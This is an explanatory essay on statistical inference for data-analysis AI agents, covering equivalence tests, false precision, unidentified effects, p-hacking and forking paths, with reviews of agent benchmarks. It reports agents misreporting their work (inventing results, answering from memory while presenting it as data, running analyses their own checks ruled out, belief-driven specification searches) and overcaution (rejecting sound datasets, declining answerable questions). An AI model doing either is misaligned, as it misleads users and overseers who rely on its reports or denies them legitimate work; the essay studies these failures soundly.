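An equivalence test reverses the usual significance test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a benefit of 0.3 or more and one against a harm of 0.3 or more. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the analyst can conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.3. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The table uses the 95% interval throughout, which is simpler and slightly stricter.

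Tanboga describes conditional equivalence testing, a procedure by Campbell and Gustafson that an agent could easily program. The agent runs the ordinary test first and the equivalence test only if the ordinary one isn't significant. If neither is significant, the result is inconclusive.

The clinic's trial could never have passed an equivalence test. With 20 people per group, the 90% interval is more than 1.0 wide, and to pass it would have to fit within a range 0.6 wide. Passing becomes possible at about 60 people per group, but even if the drug has no effect, the clinic would need about 190 per group for an 80% chance of passing. So an agent that concludes from a small sample that something "has no effect" is almost certainly claiming too much, whatever the p-value.

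The weak point of an equivalence test is the choice of limit. The 90% interval in the clinic's trial runs from about −0.1 to just under 1.0. An agent that chose a limit of 1.0 after seeing this interval could declare the drug equivalent to a placebo, even though the best estimate is one and a half times the effect that doctors care about.

### Digits the data can't support

Suppose three of a doctor's eight patients improve on a treatment, and an agent reports that "37.5% of patients improved". The division is right, but the decimal place suggests that the agent knows the improvement rate to a tenth of a percentage point. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the simplest textbook formula, runs from about 14% to 69%. An exact interval is wider, from 9% to 76%. One more improved patient would have raised the figure to 50%. The doctor would need about 9,000 patients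 to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point, and about 900,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

"Three of eight patients improved" is better than "37.5% of patients improved" because it shows the reader how small the sample is. For averages, the agent can use the standard error to decide how far to round. If the standard error is about 3 points, a drop of 4.53 points should become "about 5 points", since even the whole number is uncertain. Software often prints more digits than the estimate supports, and an agent that copies the output will report them all.

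An interval can also overstate the precision of an estimate. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 agents on simulated datasets with known answers. The agents' 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval had roughly the right centre but was too narrow. Counting ten readings from one patient as ten patients also makes an interval too narrow.

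### Writing the conclusion

The report should let a reader check the verdict without opening the code, so it should include the estimate and its interval, the number of independent units, and the smallest effect of interest, including who chose it. If the result is inconclusive, the report should also state what further data would settle the question. Saying only that more research is needed isn't enough, because that is true of almost any study.

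Here is a bad conclusion for the clinic's trial:

> The drug lowered blood pressure by 4.53 points, but this was not significant (p = 0.160), so the drug does not work.

And a better one:

> The trial was too small to show whether the drug works. Average blood pressure was about 5 points lower with the drug (20 people) than with the placebo (20 people), but the 95% interval runs from 11 points lower to 2 points higher. Reliably detecting the 3-point drop that would matter takes about 175 people per group.

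The better version is longer, but a doctor could act on it. Its figure of 175 people per group comes from the smallest effect of interest. If the agent had used the observed effect of 0.45, it would have recommended about 78 per group, and a trial of that size would miss a true 3-point drop more than half the time.

### How models reach a verdict

Language models learned about statistics from people who treated a p-value of 0.05 as the line between an effect and no effect. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether the models do the same. They gave 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude an invented trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, then asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on Drug A. They changed only the p-value and asked each question 100 times.

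Every version of ChatGPT gave different answers at p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, and so did most versions of Gemini and Claude. The evidence is practically the same at both values. If nobody knew anything about the drugs beforehand, the chance that Drug A is better is about 97.5% in either case. One can argue that "it cannot be determined" is a reasonable answer, but it would then be reasonable at both values.

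Another question needed no statistics. The models were told that one group of cancer patients had lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, and had to pick the best summary. When the options weren't explicitly limited to the people in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet answered in 1,566 of 3,000 trials that there was no difference between the groups.

Adding the ASA's principles to the prompt didn't help, although McShane and colleagues expected it to because one of the principles is not to rely on thresholds. It may have made things worse, possibly by drawing more attention to the p-value. The models tested are now more than two years old, and most had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The one reasoning model in the study, OpenAI's o3 Mini, also answered differently depending on which side of 0.05 the p-value fell. The results may not hold for current models, but they are a reason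 to doubt that a reminder in the prompt is enough.

The three-way rule has thresholds too. A p-value of 0.049 gives "supported" and one of 0.051 usually gives "inconclusive". Some statisticians would abolish verdicts for this reason. Frank Harrell, whom Tanboga quotes, would replace "positive" and "negative" with the probability of a benefit. An agent whose user wants a verdict has to set a threshold, but it can report the interval first and say when the result is close to the threshold. The choice of model can move a borderline result across the threshold. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of two ways to guide the treatment of septic shock, Cox regression gave a p-value of 0.06 for the difference in deaths, and logistic regression gave 0.022.

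More recent evidence shows that agents can notice a problem without fully reflecting it in their conclusions. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 203 life-science tasks built on real public datasets. Many tasks contained a planted problem, such as a confounding variable or a software setting that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer. The study graded separately whether the agent noticed the problem and whether its conclusions reflected it. Agents got full marks for noticing in 425 cases, but in 126 of those (30%) they got only half marks for the conclusion. In those 126 cases, a user who read only the conclusion would have missed part of the warning.

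Agents also raised false alarms. Huang and colleagues gave each model eight sound datasets, and the models accepted the data as sound in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one of its eight, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. The difference between these two models is inconclusive by the rule above, because an exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, even though the difference looks large when written as 12.5% and 62.5%. The overall result is much firmer, and it matters because users can learn very little from an agent's warning if the agent objects to most sound datasets.

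### Questions that more data can't answer

So far, the reason for drawing no conclusion has been that the sample is too small, which a larger sample would fix. But sometimes the study's design makes the question unanswerable at any sample size. Statisticians then say that the data do not *identify* the effect.

Suppose the clinic let patients choose whether to take the drug. Those who chose it also exercise more, which by itself would make their blood pressure 4 points lower, and the file has no column for exercise. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points, the two groups will differ by about 7. With 20 people per group, a typical interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, which includes the true effect of 3. With 20,000 people per group, it runs from 6.8 to 7.2, which excludes the true effect and would make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

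An agent can't tell from the numbers alone whether something outside the table influenced both the outcome and who got the treatment. It has to think about how the data came about, or ask, and it should find out who decided which people got the treatment.

Leban and colleagues tested this directly. For each task, they invented a system with known causes and effects, wrote a story describing it, and generated data from it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and soil permeability, which nobody measures, affects both irrigation and erosion. In some tasks, the available variables were not enough to work out the effect, and the correct response was to decline to answer.

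All 12 models could reconstruct what caused what in the stories, but they differed in whether they recognized what followed from it. On an exam designed to resemble real data analysis, GPT-6 Astra made the right call on about 96% of the tasks that tested whether to decline. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 48%, even though it got 98% of the answerable true-or-false-style questions right. Each run had only about 16 tasks that tested declining, so the 96% and 48% figures are rough, but several other capable models also declined only about half as often as they should have.

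The most common mistake was claiming that an effect could be identified when it couldn't, usually because of an instrument. An instrument is a variable, like the subsidy, that changes who gets the treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome. Economists estimate effects from instruments, but they need further assumptions, such as that irrigation affects every field equally. The benchmark didn't include those assumptions. Making one may be ordinary practice, but the agent has to tell the user.

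On a harder exam, GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake, declining answerable questions more often than it answered unanswerable ones. When an agent declines, it should report which of the two reasons applies, because the user's next step depends on it. The doctors can fix a small sample by recruiting more patients, but in the exercise example they would need to record exercise or assign the drug at random.

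### Whether agents stop when they should

In real work, a question can also become unanswerable because something is missing from the file. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deliberately created this situation for 18 multiple-choice questions about measurements of individual cells by removing the evidence for the correct answer from each dataset. One question asked which gene marks the cells that line blood vessels. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that this gene had been deleted from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

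Three Claude models behaved like this most of the time. After the evidence was gone, they still earned 77% of the available credit by giving the original answer. In 35% of runs they said that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. They could do this because they already knew the biology. Without any data, they got 83% of the questions right.

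The test format was partly to blame, because the agents had to pick an option and a good guess scores better than a blank. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit for original answers on the gutted datasets fell by more than half, and accuracy on the intact datasets didn't change. Anyone who builds a data analysis agent can easily apply the same fix by including "inconclusive" and "cannot be answered from these data" among the allowed verdicts.

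When the researchers reversed the evidence so that the data pointed to a different answer, the same Claude models followed the data in only 61% of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust a dataset that contradicts textbook biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. If an agent answers from memory, its report should say so, because the user will assume the answer came from the data.

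*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents decline tasks when they should, across a wider range of office and research work. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, which makes one task fine to complete and the other not. For example, an agent is asked to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version, when the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025. An agent has to get both tasks in a pair right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

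The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this for 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59% of those they should have declined. They did worst on conflicting evidence, with 28% of pairs correct. Models that were better at a task were no better at recognising when to decline it. In 74% of the failures where the problem only emerged during the work, the agent had seen the problem and carried on. Liu and colleagues tested models from before the summer of 2026, and few of their tasks involve statistics. But half of the pairs asked only for information, such as a report or a check, and models were no better at declining tasks in the other half, where a mistake could send an email or delete a file.

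*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the test that most closely resembles a full data analysis. Its 97 manufacturing tasks are built around Lean Six Sigma, a method that companies use to find and fix the causes of defects. The method has explicit rules about what an analyst must check before moving on. For example, an analyst should not analyse readings from a measuring instrument that contributes more than 30% of the variation in a study. The researchers generated pairs of datasets in which the same check, at the same point in the work, passes in one dataset and fails in the other.

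Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the check passed and they should have continued, but 19% of the time when it failed and they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, an agent calculated the failing check correctly and recorded it, then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

The 19% figure understates the quality of the agents' reports, because the automatic scoring counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent later warned the reader to ignore it. Quality-control experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped (interval 31% to 61%). In 15 of the 32 sampled cases that the automatic scoring had counted as errors, the agent had left the invalid result out of its conclusions or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A rate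 of 47% is still far too high for reports that nobody else will check.

Peng and colleagues also told the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly 79% of the time, up from 23%, but continued correctly only 67% of the time, down from 82%. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on stopping. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers instead stated the statistical rules in the prompt. A DeepSeek model improved from 19% to 44% on stopping with almost no loss elsewhere, while GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on continuing fell by 42 percentage points. Neither instruction worked for both models, so developers should test any such prompt on both adequate and inadequate data.

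Three OpenAI models did much better on a set of genetics tasks, where they made 62 of 72 stopping decisions correctly. The instructions for those tasks specified what to do when a check failed. Agents may handle "if this fails, do not run the next test" better than a threshold with no stated consequence, though other differences in the setting may also have contributed to the result.

### When a decision can't wait

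A strong objection to much of this is that people often have to act on small samples. A doctor treating a disease with 60 known patients will never see a trial with 175 people per group. A pilot study is deliberately small because it tests whether a larger study is practical. In an emergency, waiting for better data is sometimes the worst choice. An agent that answers each of these people with "inconclusive" and a list of caveats has not helped them, and they will soon stop reading the caveats.

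The EOLIA trial shows how much a verdict of "not significant" can leave out. It tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in patients with severe lung failure. Within 60 days, 35% of the ECMO group and 46% of the control group had died. The p-value was 0.09, and the published paper concluded that deaths were not significantly lower with ECMO. Tanboga describes a later Bayesian analysis of the same data. It gave an 88% chance that ECMO reduces deaths, even with a strongly sceptical prior equivalent to adding a hypothetical trial of 264 patients that found no effect.

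For a patient who is likely to die, that is useful information. Tanboga calls the evidence decisive, which is too strong. The chance that ECMO cuts deaths by at least a fifth ranged from 18% to 83%, depending on the prior. The trial gave good evidence that ECMO has some benefit, but little indication of whether the benefit is large.

The clinic's blood pressure trial is similar. With no prior information, there is a 92% chance that the drug lowers pressure at all and a 68% chance that it does so by at least 3 points. With the sceptical prior from the previous section, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, those chances fall to 84% and 34%. If the drug is cheap and safe and the alternative is no treatment, a doctor could sensibly prescribe it. If it is expensive or has serious side effects, the doctor needs good evidence that it lowers pressure by at least 3 points, which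 the trial doesn't provide.

So the agent should decline to claim that the drug works, because 40 people aren't enough to support that, but still give the estimate. The 5-point difference and its interval are the trial's results, and the user may need them today. McShane and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that models can separate the claim from the estimate. Several of the models that wouldn't say which drug was better when the p-value was above 0.05 did recommend the better-looking one when asked which to prescribe.

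Harrell takes the opposite view of small trials and, in a line that Tanboga quotes, calls underpowered trials "worse than no trials" because they can mislead readers who don't understand power and error. An agent's users are at risk of this, since they often have no statistical training and may remember the 5 points but forget the interval. That is a good reason to put the estimate and the interval in the same sentence, but it doesn't justify hiding the estimate from a doctor who has to treat someone this afternoon and would otherwise guess.

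An agent can avoid constant hedging by checking each caveat, which is useful only if it would disappear with better data. The agent can imagine the same analysis with 100 times as many people. "The interval includes both no effect and a large one" would probably no longer be true, so it is useful information about this trial. "Results should be interpreted with caution" would still apply, so the agent can delete it.

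This advice doesn't apply to effects that the data can't identify. In the example where patients chose their own treatment, the 7-point difference isn't even a rough estimate of the drug's effect, however wide the interval around it. The agent can still describe the two groups by reporting that people who took the drug had pressure 7 points lower. It should add that the data can't show how much of the gap is due to the drug, and that recording patients' exercise would help answer that.

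## How choosing among many analyses produces false findings

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski, an epidemiologist, describes filling all 11 columns of a dataset on 100 people with random noise, then asking Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. A few minutes later, the agent reported that more educated people took part in fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). It also drew a graph and said that people with no formal education reported nearly two and a half times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees.

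The agent had run many comparisons and reported the strongest result. When Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things, the agent counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value by 25 (the standard Bonferroni correction), got 0.475 and withdrew the finding. It was able to correct for the search, but did so only after a user who already suspected the problem raised it. In a fresh session on the same file, the agent instead reported that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men, and that screen time was associated with less walking among young people but more among the over-70s. It also explained why each finding mattered.

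### How quickly chance findings add up

If there is no real effect, a test has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant. With k independent tests, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real effects and the significance threshold is 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent tests and 64% with 20. Kucharski's 11 columns form 55 pairs, and 55 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 94% of the time.

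The lowest p-value from a search is also much weaker evidence than it seems. A single test of pure noise gives a p-value of 0.019 or lower 1.9% of the time, but the lowest of 25 independent p-values is that small 38% of the time. Chance doesn't so easily explain the second session's result, a difference between men and women with a p-value of 0.0001. Only about one random dataset in 180 would give a p-value that low in 55 comparisons. But the session may have run far more comparisons than that, or used a test that didn't suit the data. The first session had supposedly compared the same groups without reporting this difference, so one of the two analyses may also contain an error.

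Agents often test one hypothesis in several ways, whereas Kucharski's tested many hypotheses once each. A *specification* is one complete set of choices about which cases, variables, model and test to use. *P-hacking* is trying specifications until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. Different specifications of the same hypothesis reuse the same data, so their results tend to agree, and the formula overstates how quickly the risk of a false positive grows.

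The risk of a false positive grows quickly when an analyst can choose among several analyses. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured this risk by simulating thousands of experiments with no real effect and 20 people per group. The simulated analyst could vary a few ordinary choices and report whichever version was significant.

| What the analyst could choose | Experiments with a significant result |
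|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for sex | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Researchers make choices like these all the time, and each has good reasons behind it, but together they raise the false positive rate from 5% to 60.7%. If the company with 1,000 drugs analysed every trial this flexibly, its 900 useless drugs would produce about 546 significant findings instead of 45. Even if all 100 working drugs also produced significant findings, only about 15% of the company's significant findings would be true.

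Simmons and colleagues also used these methods on data from 20 real students. They reported a statistically significant finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people about a year and a half younger. The result depended partly on adjusting for the age of each student's father. An agent with a fixed file can't recruit more students, but it can make the other three choices, and it can make all four if a user uploads new rows and asks again.

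### Why a single analysis carries the same risk

Choosing among analyses can produce false findings even when an honest analyst runs only one test, as Gelman and Loken explained in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013). The analyst may have chosen that test after seeing the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different. The "garden" is the set of all specifications the analyst could have ended up running.

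Suppose an agent plots the results of the blood pressure trial before testing anything. The gap between drug and placebo looks larger among women, and the agent remembers that some drugs work differently in women, so it tests only the women and truthfully reports that it ran one test. But if the gap had looked larger among men, it would have found a reason to test the men. If the drug does nothing, an agent that always tests the sex with the more striking gap will get a significant result 9.75% of the time, the same rate as an agent that tests both sexes and reports the better result. If it tests whichever of four age groups has the most striking gap, the rate is 18.5%.

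A p-value describes what would happen if a study were repeated many times with no real effect, so it depends on which tests the analyst would have run in those other studies. An agent's log of executed code can't show this, because it contains only the tests that ran. The important question is whether the agent could have justified its choice of test before it saw the outcome. Unlike with a human analyst, a developer can find out what an agent would have done with different data by changing the data and running the agent again.

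### Why small samples give a search more to work with

Searching through many analyses produces larger false effects in a small sample than in a large one, but not more of them. Twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, whether the study has 40 people or 40,000. The chance stays the same because the estimate needed for significance grows with the standard error, so a false positive in the smaller study has to show a larger effect.

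With 20 people per group, the blood pressure trial has a standard error of 3.16 points. If an agent analyses only the women, and they are half the sample, its estimate will typically differ from the full-sample estimate by about 3.2 points. That is more than the 3 points the doctors care about, so the choice of sample alone can create or remove a medically important effect. With 2,000 people per group, the typical difference is only 0.3 points. If the true effect is zero and an agent makes ten independent estimates, the largest will average 4.9 points in the small trial and 0.5 in the large one.

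Kucharski's second session has the same problem. It reported that screen time and walking were correlated positively among professionals (0.44) and negatively among unemployed people (−0.31), and attributed the difference to how each group uses screens. It mentioned five occupations. If each had 20 people, the correlation between two unrelated variables would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 in 95% of groups.

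In small samples, the result can also depend on choices that would hardly matter in large ones. The chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test led to different conclusions about whether the drug caused dizziness, but with ten times as many patients and the same percentages, both would be highly significant. The rule for removing outliers matters far more in a small sample, where one mistyped reading can decide the result.

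A large sample removes only the scatter that comes from chance. Specifications that adjust for different confounders can still give different estimates, however large the sample.

### What human teams do with the same data

Analysts can get widely different results from the same dataset. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds.

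Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, again with identical data. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) find it most worrying that the choices Breznau and colleagues could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation, and about 95% remained unexplained. Still, teams with very different estimates sometimes reached the same conclusion, and only eight of 72 teams concluded that immigration reduces support.

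Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data and argued that the results varied mainly because the question was unclear. One team might want to know whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, and another whether referees treat them differently from light-skinned players in the same position. Only the second team should adjust for position, so the two teams can get different results and both be right. When Auspurg and Brüderl made the question precise and reasoned carefully about causes, they found that the results varied only within a narrow range.

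If they are right, part of the spread comes from analysts answering different versions of the question rather than from analytic error, and an agent can avoid that part by asking the user what to estimate. But an analyst can also exploit a vague question by answering whichever version gives a significant result. Two of the choices in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, which outcome to use and which conditions to compare, change the question in this way. Several agent experiments help show how much disagreement remains when everyone has the same question.

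### What happens when the same agent runs again

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested whether copies of a single model agree, given that they don't differ in training and opinions as teams of people do. Cui and Alexander gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. They asked each model to combine the files, find people who had been reappointed, and test whether departments with more appointments had higher reappointment rates. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two ways of prompting and four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, for 480 attempts in all.

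Runs with identical settings often produced different numbers, even at the least random setting. The slope of the regression line varied in size and sign. The differences mostly began during data preparation, where models varied in how they sorted tied records, parsed years or handled a missing department name. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few produced a test statistic that could lead a reader to report one. A user who runs the task once cannot tell which kind of result they got. The models wrote their code without seeing intermediate results, so an agent that can inspect its work might do better.

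*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) looks more closely at where agents' analyses differ in the experiment with 150 Claude Code agents and ten years of stock market data. The term "nonstandard errors" comes from the human finance study that the experiment imitates, and means the variation between analysts that an ordinary standard error leaves out. The agents worked in isolation. In trial runs without it, they had found and copied each other's output.

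The agents nearly agreed when the question was precise. The instructions defined the quoted spread, a measure of trading cost, as the best asking price minus the best bid. All 150 agents found that it had fallen, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year. The instructions didn't say how to measure trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. This is an unusually clear example of Auspurg and Brüderl's point, and the solution is to state whether volume was measured in dollars or shares.

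Another split is harder to excuse. Many agents tested whether the market had become more efficient by measuring how well one price movement predicts the next, but some kept the sign of that correlation and others dropped it. The median estimate was a fall of 0.6% a year among those who kept the sign and a rise of 1.6% among those who dropped it. Gao and Xiao report in their later write-up that, across the six hypotheses, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range between 0.6 and 15 times the median agent's standard error. For four of the six, the range was more than three times that standard error, so a confidence interval from any one of those reports would greatly understate the uncertainty.

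Agreement between agents can be misleading too. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% measured market efficiency with the correlation between price movements, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted volume in shares, so a user who ran Codex ten times would probably see ten reports of falling volume and conclude that the finding was robust. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, and no agent compared each period with the one before, as 58% of the human finance teams had. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this.

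Letting the agents talk to each other didn't help. After written reviews from other AI models, 42% of agents changed what they measured, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Then each agent read the five highest-rated reports. On some questions the estimates converged sharply. On volume, the top reports were split between dollars and shares, and 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents that switched in both directions like this were copying, so their agreement on other questions is weak evidence that they found the right method.

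*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) directly compared agents with people on the football data. Three data scientists scored how strongly each of the 29 human reports supported a link between skin tone and red cards. By that measure, 76% of the human analyses concluded "yes", compared with 86% of the agents' analyses. The agents' scores clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human scores were spread more evenly. People therefore disagree at least as much as agents do, but someone using agents can produce 100 analyses in an afternoon and pick one, which a single human team can't do.

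### How an analyst's expectations steer the search

Random variation between runs is a problem, but a user who gets one report at least gets a random draw. The results are worse if something pushes every choice in the same direction. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu tested this by giving agents five different attitudes towards the hypothesis. They crossed these attitudes with four models and three datasets, for 4,946 runs. The datasets were the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

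The agents' estimates differed widely even though each agent had to estimate the same specified quantity, so different readings of the question can't explain much of the disagreement. On the TV news question, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among the runs that a separate AI auditor had accepted as valid. The auditor rejected a third of all runs, some for inventing results.

The five attitudes ranged from a sceptic who thought the hypothesis was probably false to an agent told to produce the strongest possible support for it. Between these extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the TV news data and by 66 points on the programming trial. Most of that gap came from ordering agents to search for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible without that order made only a modest difference. Different models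 with the same attitude also often disagreed substantially on the football and programming data.

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much of the scatter comes from undocumented choices. They gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams that had analyzed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

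Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect of belief alone. They used the immigration data and three other datasets, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two personas with opposing views, such as one who wanted much tougher immigration laws and one who wanted looser ones. Both were told to analyse the data rigorously, and neither was told to reach a particular result. They ran 20 agents per persona. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then picked one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

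The agents' findings followed their beliefs on all four questions. The immigration question allowed a comparison with humans, because 42 of the original teams had stated a position beforehand. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for welfare programmes per percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. A similar gap appeared when the researchers fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, so different interpretations of the question don't fully explain the disagreement.

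Next, they shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas' estimates still differed by 0.008. A chance correlation in the shuffled data would push both estimates the same way, so it wouldn't separate them. This gap, about 40% as large as the one in the real data, therefore came entirely from how the agents searched for and chose analyses.

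Because the agents logged all 100 specifications, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap arose. In the first round, opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as each persona concentrated more on the kinds of analysis that suited it. Specifications based on the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those based on the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. The final choice widened the gap further, since agents tended to report a result that fitted their beliefs better than the average of their last round. Both the exploration and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

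The logs also contain a clear case of forking paths. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran a simple regression and saw almost the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably confounded the result, and that it would adjust for them next. This criticism is sensible, but the anti-immigration agent didn't raise it. If agents check only the results they dislike, the final result will be biased even if every individual check is sound.

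After pooling the specifications from both personas and a neutral one, and removing those that failed an AI review, the researchers had 4,392 analyses of the same question. 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest gave a positive one. The researchers use this pool to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run. The survey has about 152,000 respondents, but immigration levels differ only between countries and years, and there are only about 107 combinations of the two. The effective sample size for this question is therefore closer to 107 than to 152,000, which makes it easier to find a desired result by trying many specifications.

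Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration data with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that stating a belief in the prompt did not detectably shift the estimates. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an opening line that described it as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five of 20 for Claude and from three to four of 20 for GPT-5.5.

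These results conflict less than they appear to. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should give a smaller gap. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged the estimates from all the models an agent had run, so their average can't show whether the agent favoured a convenient estimate at the end. The verdicts could show that, but with 20 runs per condition, the result is inconclusive: the 95% interval for the change in Claude's support rate runs from about −8 to +38 percentage points. The prompts in the Miao experiment also pushed agents harder than "belief alone" suggests. Every round began by reminding the agent to recall its perspective, and the personas told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible.

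The most cautious interpretation is that a belief mentioned once may have little effect, but has more when an agent keeps returning to it during a long search that must end in a single headline result. Agents often run long searches even without encouragement. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran an average of 53 specifications per attempt with the neutral prompt, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. Running many specifications can be useful if the report shows all of them, but if it shows only one, the reader needs to know how the agent chose it.

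### When a model also creates the data

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed dataset, but agents increasingly create some of the columns themselves by labelling text. For example, a manager might hand over 2,000 customer reviews and ask whether one shop gets more complaints than another. Before testing anything, the agent has to choose a model to label the reviews, write a prompt and decide what counts as a complaint. Each of these choices is another fork, made before all the usual ones.

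Labelling errors can shrink a real difference or create a false one. Suppose complaints make up 40% of one shop's reviews and 20% of the other's, and the model mislabels a random fifth of all reviews. The measured rates will be 44% and 32%, so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. Now suppose both shops have a complaint rate of 30%, but one has sarcastic customers and the model mislabels a third of their complaints as praise. That shop's measured rate falls to 20%, creating a false difference of 10 points. Labelling more reviews would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

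Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often using language models to label data changes a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models tested, and half were wrong with small models. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

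Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing the model and prompt, without changing the statistical analysis, and the finished paper would look normal. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant effect. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination gave a significant effect in the wrong direction.

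The 31% needs careful interpretation because Baumann and colleagues treated a non-significant result from human labels as the absence of an effect. As with the 40-person trial, such a result may only mean that there were too few data. The error rate was close to 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, where tiny changes in the labels can change whether a result is significant. Some of the "wrong conclusions" therefore reflect only small differences in the same weak evidence. The models are also more than a year old, and better models made fewer errors.

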